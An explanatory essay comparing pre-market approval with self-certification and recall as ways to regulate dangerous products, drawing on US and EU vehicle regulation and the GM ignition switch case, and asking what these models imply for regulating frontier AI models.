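# Pre-market approval versus self-certification with recall for frontier AI

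## What is the difference between approving a product before sale and recalling it afterwards?

Pre-market approval and self-certification with recall are two ways for a government to protect the public from dangerous products. Under pre-market approval, a maker may not release a product until an outside body approves it. Under self-certification, the maker itself declares that the product meets the legal standards and puts it on sale. If the product then proves unsafe, the maker must recall it, which means repairing, replacing or withdrawing it.

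Cars are regulated under both systems. In the European Union, authorities check that vehicles meet the standards before anyone may market them, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no authority's permission, according to *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. Governments now face the same choice over the most capable AI models. They could require a developer to satisfy an outside examiner before release, or let it certify its own model and hold it responsible for what goes wrong.

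### From the maker's word to a licence

Self-certification is the lightest arrangement. Standards bodies call it a supplier's declaration of conformity, which Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* defines as a procedure in which the supplier gives assurance that the product fulfils specified requirements. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* section requires car manufacturers to certify each vehicle to the dealer at delivery. It prohibits anyone from issuing the certificate if, using reasonable care, they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect.

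In third-party certification, an outside body, rather than the maker, certifies the product. That body may be a private laboratory, and the maker can sell without a certificate unless the law requires one. The American standards agency NIST notes in a presentation on secure software that the certifier has no interest in the deal between buyer and seller but does have a financial interest in the assessment.

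Under type approval, the state decides whether a product complies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle satisfies the relevant requirements. The authority judges the design after a testing body, called the technical service, has examined a sample. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, so the European system also relies on the manufacturer's declaration, but only on the narrower question of whether each vehicle matches the approved type. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes two separate permissions in American aviation, a type certificate for the aircraft's design and a production certificate for the right to build copies of it.

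Licensing can reach furthest, because the authority controls who may carry on an activity at all and can step in before a product exists. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes a similar requirement for AI, under which developers would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that releasing the model would be safe, before development began. Type approval and licences to sell are forms of pre-market approval, and so is third-party certification where the law makes it a condition of sale.

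The length of the examination varies widely, even within one country. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) cites an average of twelve years from a drug's first laboratory tests to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and three to seven years for medical devices. The tests that led to authorization of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner took less than two years.

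### How a recall comes about

Before a recall, someone has to establish that something is wrong with the product, and often the manufacturer does. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* section, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the government, owners and dealers. Otherwise, the regulator can open a defect investigation based on complaints, crashes or other reports from the field. The Secretary of Transportation must give the manufacturer a chance to argue that there is no safety defect. If unpersuaded, the Secretary must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy.

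The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the first appeals ruling on the American defect rules, illustrates how slowly evidence of a defect can build. General Motors introduced a three-piece wheel for pickup trucks in the fall of 1959 and fitted some 810,000 to about 200,000 trucks before dropping the option in 1965. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the road-safety agency about an accident in which one of the wheels had failed, and the agency began to investigate. GM's records showed 53 failures. In the litigation that followed, the government produced sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, but the agency answered that 96 percent of the known failures had occurred at loads below the wheel's specified strength.

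In November 1970 the government ordered GM to send defect notices, and in 1974 it won in the trial court. A year later the appeals court sent the case back for a trial on the overloading question. Some of the delay was because Congress had passed the safety act only in 1966. In the meantime, GM had mailed warnings to 280,000 owners and replaced about 66,000 wheels under a settlement. But more than six years after Nader's letter, the courts still had not settled whether the wheel was defective.

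The ruling also set out what the government must prove. A vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable abuse by owners but not from ordinary age and wear. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the government need not show the cause of the failures. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C. later held in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that any more than trivial number of failures from a defect creates a presumption against the whole class of vehicles, which the manufacturer must then rebut.

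In their pure forms the two regimes compare like this:

| | Pre-market approval | Self-certification with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An outside authority | The maker at first; an authority or court if trouble appears |
| When? | Before the first sale | At sale, and again once failures accumulate |
| On what evidence? | Tests on a sample and the maker's documents | The maker's own tests, then complaints, crashes and field failures |
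| Who carries the burden of proof? | The maker must show that the product complies | The authority must show that the product is defective |
| What if the decision was wrong? | A dangerous product goes on sale with official backing, or buyers wait for a safe one | People already own the dangerous product, and the maker must reach them and fix it |

### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper can make a false approval, which lets a dangerous product through, or a false refusal, which stops or delays a safe one. The victims of a false approval can be identified, and some of them take legal action. Nobody can tell which people would have lived if a safe product had arrived sooner, so their number has to be estimated with a model.

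*Steering Towards Safety* (Reiferson 2023), a law-journal article on self-driving cars, cites a model by Adam Thierer and Caleb Watney, who projected that a 5 percent slowdown in the deployment of automated vehicles would lead to 15,500 additional deaths over 31 years, and a 25 percent slowdown to 112,400 over 40 years. These totals depend on automated cars turning out much safer than human drivers, which an approval test would have to establish.

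The case for acting later is that use reveals problems that testing cannot. The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval because studies of several hundred to several thousand patients cannot reveal every side effect, according to its *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about one chance in four of including a case. Once a million people have taken the drug, the pattern may be clear, but around a hundred of them will have been seriously harmed. Late discoveries like this are common. In a medical-journal study reported by the Alliance for Patient Access, an advocacy group, 71 of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 had a safety event afterwards.

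In the basic model of *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023), a regulator can block an activity at the start, or allow it, learn its true effect after one period, and then order the firm to undo it at a cost. If the firm would go ahead anyway, the regulator should block the activity only if it looks harmful on average and the cost of undoing it exceeds a certain threshold.

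Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a product is equally likely to bring society a gain of 10 a year or a loss of 12, with five more years to come after a trial year. The trial year costs 1 on average. If the product turns out well, the later years bring 50; if badly, the regulator pays *k* to end it. The expected result is

−1 + ½ × 50 − ½ × *k*,

which is positive as long as *k* is below 48. A regulator who can withdraw the product for less than that should let it out and watch, even though the first year looks like a losing bet. Now raise the possible loss from 12 a year to 80. The trial year then costs 35 on average, more than the 25 that the later years can be expected to return, and the regulator should block the product even if withdrawal were free.

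The model favours the later regime by assuming that the truth comes out completely and on schedule, which did not happen with the truck wheels. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that firms may raise *k* on purpose. Their example is Facebook, which began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after buying the company, so that a forced break-up would cost more. On the other hand, the threat of a later reversal can deter firms from launching something worthwhile.

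### Why most regimes are mixtures

Authorities that approve products keep the power to recall them. If authorities in a European country find that an approved vehicle presents a serious risk and the manufacturer does not correct it adequately, they can restrict sales or order a recall. Under the European Union regulation, the registered owner gets the repair free. AI medical devices have also been recalled after passing FDA review; *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a sign that review before sale does not catch every safety problem. The FDA partly addresses changes to devices after approval through the predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance the modifications a manufacturer may make and the conditions that trigger a new review.

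Under American self-certification, vehicle makers judge for themselves whether their vehicles meet standards written by the government. The U.S. Code's *Standards* section requires those standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* (2022) prohibits the sale of vehicles that don't meet them. Objective terms matter because a maker's declaration means little unless the standard has a clear pass mark.

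The two systems still do not fit together easily. According to *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, by the German car industry association VDA, the United States cannot join the 1958 international agreement on vehicle rules because that agreement is based on type approval. A separate agreement followed in 1998. There is still no common global framework, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level*, a page last revised in February 2026. When the consultancy CSES reviewed the European rules, it found no support for switching to the American system, which people expected to bring more uncertainty, more checks after sale and more lawsuits.

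### Frontier models, and how far the comparison with cars goes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early proposal for regulating such models, narrows the term to models that could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers train frontier models on huge collections of text and other data, often starting with predicting the next piece of a text, and the resulting systems have surprisingly broad abilities. Developers release them as chatbots, as services that other companies build into their software, or as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

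An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation might measure whether the model can break into a computer network, and another whether it refuses when a user asks it to. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the misuse of a dangerous ability, such as extra training that makes the model more likely to refuse risky instructions. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess these risks before release and outside experts to review the results. Their options for enforcement form a scale much like the one for cars, from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority that can punish violations, to licences to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one.

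Cars offer a useful comparison because Europe and the United States are both large markets and have regulated similar products in opposite ways for decades. The comparison is imperfect because the standards differ as well as the method of checking them. ETSC lists equipment that new European cars must have and American ones need not, including drowsiness warnings and speed assistance. But the American standard for automatic emergency braking in cars, due in September 2029 if it is upheld in court, is stricter than the European one. A difference in road deaths would therefore not by itself show which method works better.

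The bigger difficulty is the kind of product being approved. A car's design is largely fixed when it goes on sale, and engineers know the main ways it can hurt people, so an examiner can devise a test for each. This approach can work even for a car's AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a procedure in which an authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and a range of disturbances the system must withstand, and the developer uses statistical tests to show that the system stays within the limit. For an automatic emergency braking system, the procedure yields a certificate with a defined scope and a clear trigger for recertification. The paper leaves open how to govern general-purpose models.

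A braking system has one function, but people use a general-purpose AI model in ways its developer never listed, and new techniques can make the model more capable after release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore asked developers to repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards whenever significant new information about a released model's capabilities emerges.

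## How does American self-certification work, and what has it missed?

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 first brought American carmakers under federal safety regulation. Congress passed it unanimously, according to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst. A new agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was to write rules that would push manufacturers to develop safety equipment they would not have built on their own, with cost a secondary concern. Congress added the power to oversee recalls almost as an afterthought, since faulty equipment caused very few accidents. Yet manufacturers recalled nearly 100 million vehicles in 2014 and 2015 combined, about two for every five registered in the country.

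### One car, from standard to repair

General Motors (GM) launched the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car, in 2004, and itself certified that each one met the NHTSA safety standards that applied. The law professor Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, counts about 50 such standards already in place by 1976, for everything from brakes and fuel tanks to windshield wipers. NHTSA may buy certified cars on the market and test them, as Reiferson notes, and a car that fails a standard is subject to recall.

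Manufacturers must report safety defects even when they break no standard. If GM determined that the Cobalt had a safety defect, it had five working days to tell NHTSA and explain, in a chronology, how it reached that decision. NHTSA checks these chronologies for signs of delay and can open a separate inquiry into late reporting. Because the five days start only when a company decides that a defect affects safety, the company has a reason to keep studying the question. Since 1974 manufacturers have had to pay for the repair, and in 2015 Congress extended that duty from ten years to fifteen.

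### What makes a fault a defect

The Act barely defines a defect, so NHTSA built on the truck-wheel ruling of 1975 and similar ones. According to Mashaw and Harfst, the agency holds that repeated failures of a critical part, such as a brake or a steering component, amount to a safety defect even if nobody has crashed.

In 1988, NHTSA lost a case against GM over cars whose rear wheels, it alleged, locked too early under braking. The agency could not identify a broken part. It had drivers' complaints, some of which its own publicity may have prompted, and the cars did no worse than comparable models from other makers. The appeals court held that a weakness common to the whole industry should be addressed through a new standard. Recalls can therefore deal with a car that is worse than its rivals but are of little use against a danger that all cars share.

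### From complaint to recall order

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation is responsible for finding defects. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reports that the office had 13 people looking for possible defects, 20 investigating them and 8 overseeing recalls.

Most cases start with complaints from drivers. Nearly 78,000 arrived in 2014, or about 330 each working day, and one employee read all of them first. He spent about half his day on other duties, which left him less than a minute for each complaint. He sent roughly one in ten to eight more specialised screeners, and nothing ensured that anyone would look at the rest again. He estimated that half to three-quarters of all the complaints named the wrong part of the car.

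After Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, NHTSA also began requiring early-warning reports from manufacturers. Every quarter, manufacturers submit counts of warranty claims, customer complaints and similar records. They also submit every claim or notice of a death or injury, and copies of certain field reports, which describe individual failures. Manufacturers sort incidents under 24 codes, although a car may have more than 15,000 components. NHTSA staff told the auditors that a manufacturer could file a fault in a seat-mounted air bag under air bags, seats or electrical system. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the code for fire.

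NHTSA had never used its authority to inspect manufacturers' records. The director of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its early-warning reports. NHTSA employees had asked the company about inconsistencies by early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014. The early-warning system is therefore also a form of self-certification, and it too depends on the maker's honesty and care.

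A screener who spots a pattern writes a proposal, and the heads of the investigative divisions accept it, reject it or pass it to a panel. If they open a case, it begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for its records of the problem. The agency then closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, with more detailed inspections and tests. If the evidence supports a recall, NHTSA asks the manufacturer for one. It moves towards a formal order only if the manufacturer refuses, and it rarely issues one. Ralph Nader complained in 2014 that NHTSA had not ordered a recall in 35 years. Mashaw and Harfst answer that it doesn't need to, because manufacturers expect to lose in court and dread the publicity, so they settle.

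In 2013, the defects office did not investigate 32 of 56 proposed cases on cars and light trucks, and it recorded no reason for 18 of those 32. About 70 percent of the investigations it opened in 2011 and 2012 ended in a recall, but the Office of Inspector General found that officials preferred cases likely to end that way and so risked passing over serious hazards. One division chief worried that investigations without a recall would hurt the agency's credibility with manufacturers.

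Staff also disagreed about how much proof they needed to propose an investigation. NHTSA's lawyers said the agency had to show that a problem was severe, and either show that it was frequent or identify its cause. The head of the screeners wanted all three before he would propose an investigation, so screeners tried to do engineering work they had little training for, and one froze a brake part to see how ice would affect it.

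NHTSA's administrator accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations but defended the defects office's output. He wrote that over ten years it had carried out 1,060 defect investigations that led to 1,889 recalls, with 28 screeners, analysts and investigators for 265 million vehicles. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the office still had not carried out the training plan it wrote in response to a 2011 audit.

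### The General Motors ignition switch

The Cobalt's ignition switch turned too easily. If the driver's knee bumped the key ring, the key could slip from "Run" to "Accessory", which shut off the engine and with it the power steering and power brakes. It also cut power to the module that controlled the air bags, so they might not inflate if the driver lost control and hit a tree.

GM admitted most of what follows in a settlement attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM's specification for its ignition switch required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn the key out of "Run". Early versions repeatedly failed the supplier's tests in 2001 and 2002. One supplier engineer reported a value as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The GM engineer in charge, "tired of the switch from hell",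 approved it anyway, because a fix threatened the switch's electrical performance and the production schedule. GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion in 2002 and then in the Cobalt. An examiner checking the cars against federal standards would have had no reason to measure the torque, because the 15 newton-centimetre minimum was GM's own requirement. An examiner with access to the test records could have seen the failures before either car went on sale.

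Drivers began to report stalls almost immediately. GM's engineers opened an inquiry in November 2004, the first of six in about five years, and closed it because none of the fixes represented "an acceptable business case". In June 2005 two GM executives responsible for safety drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch it off, but GM told reporters that it did not consider this a safety issue. GM also turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Instead it sent dealers a bulletin offering an insert for the key, which only about 430 customers received. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention.

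The GM engineers on the case in 2004 and 2005 treated a car that switched itself off at speed as an inconvenience. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM later hired to investigate, told senators that these engineers did not know the air bags would fail when the key turned (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). GM had a review committee of engineers from across the vehicle that should have helped them, since its members were supposed to recognise when a problem in one system affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). Some GM employees had understood since 2001 that a loss of power would disable the air bags.

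In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one for new cars and kept the old part number. This made later cars safer but left the weaker switch in those already on the road. Because the part number had not changed, GM's investigators could not work out for years why the crashes involved only older models. When one of them asked the engineer about changes to the switch, he denied making any that mattered.

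Meanwhile, a mother of three died in an Ion in July 2004, a 16-year-old in a Cobalt in July 2005, and two more teenagers in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006. By early 2011, GM lawyers handling the resulting claims had noticed a recurring "anomaly" in the ignition switch. In the spring of 2012, GM engineers visited a salvage yard, felt how loosely a Cobalt's key turned, and sent a colleague to buy scales for weighing fish so they could measure the force. By the end of May they had confirmed the problem with proper equipment. GM told NHTSA about the problem in February 2014. In the meantime, its dealers had sold used cars with the bad switch under a GM certificate that covered the ignition system.

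Valukas and the prosecutors disagree about those last two years. In Valukas's account, GM staff understood the problem in 2013, when an expert working for a victim's lawyer took two switches apart and found that they differed. Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. But in the settlement, GM admitted that some of its staff had known of the safety defect from about the spring of 2012 and had kept it outside the normal recall process while the company prepared its explanation. The admission deserves more weight than Valukas's account, especially because he was also acting as GM's lawyer. The prosecutors addressed the agreement to him and two colleagues in that role. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, had already called his report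 a corporate defence against criminal charges.

The first recall covered about 700,000 cars, and the total soon reached 2.59 million. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, but its compensation fund had accepted 114 death claims by June 2015. That September, Bloomberg's *GM to pay $900 million after probe* (2015) reported at least 124 deaths linked to the switch. GM dismissed 15 employees, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. Congress has never made it a crime simply to break the five-day reporting rule, so prosecutors charged the company with concealing facts from a regulator and with wire fraud, and agreed to drop the case after three years of good behaviour. They charged no individuals. The largest fine NHTSA could then impose for recall violations was $35 million, which Congress tripled in 2015.

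### What NHTSA had in its files

Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected models, and GM sent it about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. These could concern any kind of fault, but some described the switch fault exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. She wrote that the slightest touch to the switch would shut the car off, and called this "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one".

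After the crash that killed the two teenagers in Wisconsin, a state trooper noted that the ignition switch was in the accessory position and concluded that this had kept the air bags from deploying. He also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts that had turned off while moving. GM gave his report to NHTSA in 2007. According to the Office of Inspector General, two employees of the defects office reviewed it, and neither recorded his finding. Another branch of NHTSA had investigated the same crash and reported the switch as a possible cause, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed that report.

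NHTSA came closest to acting in the autumn of 2007, when a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. The panel rejected the proposal without recording its reasons. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. An air bag specialist had also argued that the complaint rate was about the same as for similar cars, the kind of comparison that had helped GM win in 1988. NHTSA's head of enforcement wanted the staff to "jump on" the problem. The screener was told to keep watching it, but he left in 2008 and nobody took over the task.

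NHTSA also failed to act on later warning signs. In 2011 it compared 22 models with possible air bag problems, and the Cobalt ranked second for reported injuries and fourth for deaths. In 2012 GM began submitting its field reports in a newer file format that NHTSA's software could not read. Before the recall, NHTSA staff read only one of the 13 reports that the auditors thought might relate to the ignition switch.

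The trooper picked out the right few complaints from 9,266 before hindsight made that easy, using one wrecked car and a public website. NHTSA had more data than he did, but its screeners hadn't been trained in when air bags are supposed to deploy. A few people who understood the reports it had would probably have helped the agency more than additional reports.

### Did the courts push NHTSA from standards to recalls?

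Congress had expected NHTSA to improve safety mainly by writing standards. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990), an influential account, argues that the agency turned to recalls because they fared better in court. Manufacturers could challenge a rule before anyone had to obey it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases decided between 1968 and 1978. In the most important case, in 1972, a court sent back a rule on air bags and other automatic restraints because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely enough. Judges also wanted evidence from the road that a technology worked, which was hard to get for equipment that few cars yet had. In recall cases, NHTSA needed only to show that parts were failing, and it kept winning them in the 1970s.

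Coglianese tested this against the record and found that the timing did not fit. NHTSA lost three court cases over its rules in 1972, yet it issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before the defeats. The average then fell to 19 a year over the decade from 1977. New proposals dropped sharply only after October 1974, when Congress struck down an unpopular rule that had produced cars that would not start until people buckled up. Coglianese also points to a shrinking budget and to existing standards, which by the mid-1970s covered most parts of a car. Manufacturers started many recalls on their own, and the defect recalls that NHTSA initiated rose only briefly after its court victories, then declined for several years.

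In a 2017 article, Mashaw and Harfst reply that raw counts don't show how the rules themselves changed. Over the following thirty years, opponents challenged NHTSA's rules in court only seven times, and none of the challengers was a major manufacturer. Mashaw and Harfst argue that this was because the agency had stopped asking for anything the industry would fight, and mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing, such as electronic stability control. They blame Congress, the White House and public opinion as well as the courts.

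Coglianese is more convincing about the courts, since a shock in 1972 does not explain a decline that began years later. The broader claim holds up better. In the same 1974 law, Congress rebuked NHTSA over a rule and strengthened its recall powers, and the agency could infer that Congress preferred recalls to rules. This matters for self-certification because a manufacturer certifies its cars only against existing standards. If those standards lag behind industry practice, certification adds little, and the defects office has to catch the remaining problems. *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2022) defends the system as flexible and presents it as a model of regulation that can support safety and innovation as technology changes.

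It is harder to tell whether the emphasis on recalls has led to more deaths. In a crash survey that NHTSA published in 2008, the vehicle's condition was to blame in only 130 of 5,471 cases, and some of those were probably due to poor maintenance. Driver error accounts for far more crashes, and a standard can make those easier to avoid or survive, while a recall usually cannot. Mashaw and Harfst estimate that recalls would cost roughly $4 billion a year if every owner came in for the repair, and they doubt that most recalls would pass the cost-benefit test required of NHTSA's rules. They cite one statistical study that found recalls cut a model's accidents by about 10 percent, but critics say it did not rule out other causes.

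The evidence favors standards over recalls less clearly than it first appears to. NHTSA estimates that required safety technologies saved about 1,400 lives a year from 1968 to 1978 and about 14,100 a year from 1991 to 2001. Much of that increase may come from wider seat belt use rather than newer rules, since use rose from about 14 percent in 1983 to nearly 80 percent two decades later. Defects cause only a small share of crashes, but this doesn't prove that recalls achieve little, because manufacturers may build reliable cars partly because they fear recalls.

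## How does European type approval work, and who checks the examiners?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new hatchback throughout the European Union. It must first choose an approval authority, which does not have to be in the country where it builds the car.

Under the European Union's 2018 regulation, which has applied since September 2020, a manufacturer can apply to only one authority for each type of car. It submits a folder of drawings, photographs and technical data, and declares that no authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the same type. A manufacturer that fails in one country can't try the same design in another, and an authority must reject a lightly altered version under a new name. The manufacturer can seek approval for the whole car in one operation, or first collect separate certificates for its systems and components.

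### Tests and the certificate

The technical service that tests the car must hold a designation from the authority. It may use its own facilities or supervise tests at the manufacturer's. For some low-risk items, the manufacturer's own laboratory can run the tests if it is accredited and separate from the design department. The UK government's *A vision for GB type approval* (2024) gives tyre installation and the space for the registration plate as examples. (Britain kept the European framework after leaving the Union.)

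The test cars must be representative of the type. Where the rules allow a range of test conditions, the technical service may choose any value within it, which makes it harder to tune a car to one known test. The service can also demand access to the car's software and algorithms. If the authority agrees, computer simulation can replace some physical tests.

The authority checks the test results and the manufacturer's arrangements for production, then grants or refuses approval. If it finds that a car presents a serious risk to safety, it must refuse approval even if the car meets every rule. An authority could have refused to approve the Chevrolet Cobalt if it had known about the ignition switch defect, but its technical services test mainly what the rules require.

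Once one member state has approved a type of car, the others may not block the sale or registration of cars that comply, except through a formal procedure for dangerous or non-compliant vehicles. Since July 2026 the manufacturer has had to supply each car's certificate of conformity as electronic data, which registration authorities in every member state can consult.

### When the factory or the design changes

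An approval covers a design, but the factory may build something slightly different. Checks on conformity of production are meant to catch this. The authority takes samples at the manufacturer's premises as often as the technical rules require, or at least every three years if the rules set no interval. When it repeats a test, it must choose the conditions at random within the permitted range. If the cars no longer match the approved type, the authority must either make the manufacturer correct production or withdraw the approval.

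Manufacturers also change designs on purpose, and must report any change to the details in the approval file. If the change needs no new tests, the authority revises the file. If it needs new tests or alters the certificate itself, the authority issues an extension. A change too large for an extension requires a new approval. GM's quiet replacement of the Cobalt switch under the old part number would have broken the reporting rule if the file had described the switch in enough detail, but the authority would still have depended on GM to report it.

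Software makes changes more frequent, and many now reach cars that people already own. United Nations Regulation No 156 sets out how manufacturers should manage updates so that cars still meet the requirements of their original approval. The UK government planned to make it mandatory in 2024. For passenger cars and vans, the authority must check an approval against current law seven years after the approval file was last updated, but it need not repeat the tests.

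### The 1958 agreement

Much of the European rulebook comes from an agreement concluded in Geneva in March 1958. Its third revision states that the aim is to reduce technical barriers to international trade (United Nations, 2016). The member countries write common regulations for vehicles and their parts. A country can join without applying every regulation, but if it applies one, it must accept approvals that other countries grant under that regulation (Article 3, reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle rules).

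The regulations come from the World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which the European Union votes. Most of the Union's approval requirements now refer directly to these regulations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). In Britain they cover about 75 percent of the subjects in passenger-vehicle approval. In 2026, Cambodia and Mongolia joined the agreement for adopting the regulations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations*.

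Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the same test in every country. But if one authority wrongly approves a part, that part can end up in cars sold in dozens of countries.

### Why nobody looked twice

Before 2020, this system had few ways to correct a careless examiner. Manufacturers chose the authority and the technical service, and paid for the tests. An authority with a reputation for strictness could lose applicants and their fees to another country's authority. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency historically issued about a fifth of the approvals for the whole European market, which shows that approvals could cluster in one country and leave the rest of Europe dependent on its work. This doesn't show that the agency was lax, since manufacturers may prefer an authority for its expertise or speed.

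Governments had little reason to retest cars approved in another country, because they would pay for the tests while drivers across Europe shared the benefit. According to an EUbusiness Q&A on the reform, national checks on cars already on the market had been "virtually non-existent".

The Commission had noticed the gap before the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in 2015. According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, a 2013 assessment found the existing framework appropriate for its main goals of harmonisation, a working internal market and fair competition, but found that it needed rules on market surveillance, meaning checks on products already on sale. All three goals are about trade, and a system can achieve them while its examiners miss dangerous or polluting cars, as long as it treats every manufacturer alike.

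### What the 2018 regulation changed

The reform kept approval before sale and added several layers of checking on top of it.

| Who or what is checked | Who does the checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Technical services | The authority that designated them | At least every 30 months, with a visit; designation expires after five years |
| Approval authorities | Authorities from two other member states | At least every five years, unless all their technical services are accredited |
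| Approval authorities | The European Commission | Normally once in five years, for no more than three days |
| Vehicles on the market | National market surveillance authorities | One test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, and at least five tests |
| Vehicles on the market | The European Commission | No minimum number |

The market checks are the largest change. A country that registers two million new vehicles a year must test at least 50, including at least ten for emissions. Ten million registrations across the Union would require about 250 tests, plus a few more because small countries must do at least five. That is very few for catching badly built cars, but it is more useful for catching a bad design, because every car of a type shares it and one well-chosen test can expose a fault in hundreds of thousands of vehicles. The regulation requires authorities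 to consider complaints and outside test results when choosing what to test.

Outside testers can get the data they need to repeat the approval tests if they have suitable facilities and a legitimate interest. Their results can prompt an official check, but only tests by or for the authorities count as proof of a violation. This protects manufacturers from badly run tests, but an outside group with good evidence still needs an authority willing to act on it.

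The checks on the authorities are less thorough. The Commission announces its visit in advance, tells the authority who is coming and normally stays two days. The assessors also examine a random sample of past approvals, and they probably learn more from this than from the visit. Each country must keep its approval and market surveillance authorities independent of each other, but both may belong to the same organisation.

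Technical services face closer scrutiny. Each new applicant is assessed by either a national accreditation body or a joint team with members from at least two other member states and the Commission. If a technical service later proves incompetent and its own government does nothing, the Commission can suspend it or withdraw its designation. Certificates based on its tests generally remain valid, though, unless someone finds that the data behind them was false or withheld. Technical services that held a designation before the reform had to pass a new assessment to keep it beyond July 2022.

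Manufacturers still pay technical services directly, so the oldest conflict of interest survived the reform. Members of the European Parliament had tried to change this, according to an earlier EUbusiness article. They had also wanted the Commission to approve each country's programme of market checks. Under the final regulation, countries only submit their plans each year to a forum of national authorities, which can make recommendations.

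### The Commission's power to overrule

Before the reform, the authority that had approved a car usually decided whether the approval was a mistake. That authority still decides first, but the Commission can now test cars at its own expense. If the Commission hires a technical service for this, it must not use the one that tested the car for approval. The Commission must publish a report that names the manufacturer and describes any violation.

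A dispute can also start with a national authority. Suppose the Dutch authorities find that the Spanish-approved hatchback presents a serious risk, and they restrict its sale. The other countries and the Commission then have one month to object. If nobody does, every member state must take similar measures. If somebody objects, the Commission consults both sides and decides for the whole Union. When the fault lies in the approval itself, the Dutch can refuse to recognise it. If the Spanish authority then defends its approval, the Commission again decides.

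When it makes such a decision, the Commission can fine a company up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, or up to €105 million for 3,500 cars. The American limit for recall violations, as raised in 2015, was $105 million regardless of the number of cars. The Commission cannot add its fine to a national penalty for the same violation, so a country can block a large European fine by imposing even a small penalty first.

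The European duty to report dangers is also stricter on paper. A manufacturer must inform the authorities immediately if a vehicle presents a serious risk, whereas the American five-day rule applies only after the company has reached a decision. In practice, the European authorities still depend on someone telling them about the risk.

### The record since 2020

Member states had until 1 September 2025 to tell the Commission how they had applied the approval and market surveillance procedures. Teffer (2026), a journalist at the Dutch outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for those reports in May 2026. It released three, including ones from Finland and Latvia, and Teffer noted that only three of the 27 member states had reported. The Commission was supposed to use the reports in an evaluation of the whole regulation, including the Commission's own testing, due by September 2026.

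The other 24 countries may still have made checks, since they have separate duties to send the forum their plans every year and their findings every two years. But a reform meant to make national authorities answerable to one another has a problem if most of them ignore one of its deadlines. Penalties are even harder to track. A country that imposed none in a given year doesn't have to report, so the lack of a report may mean that it found nothing to punish or that it did not look.

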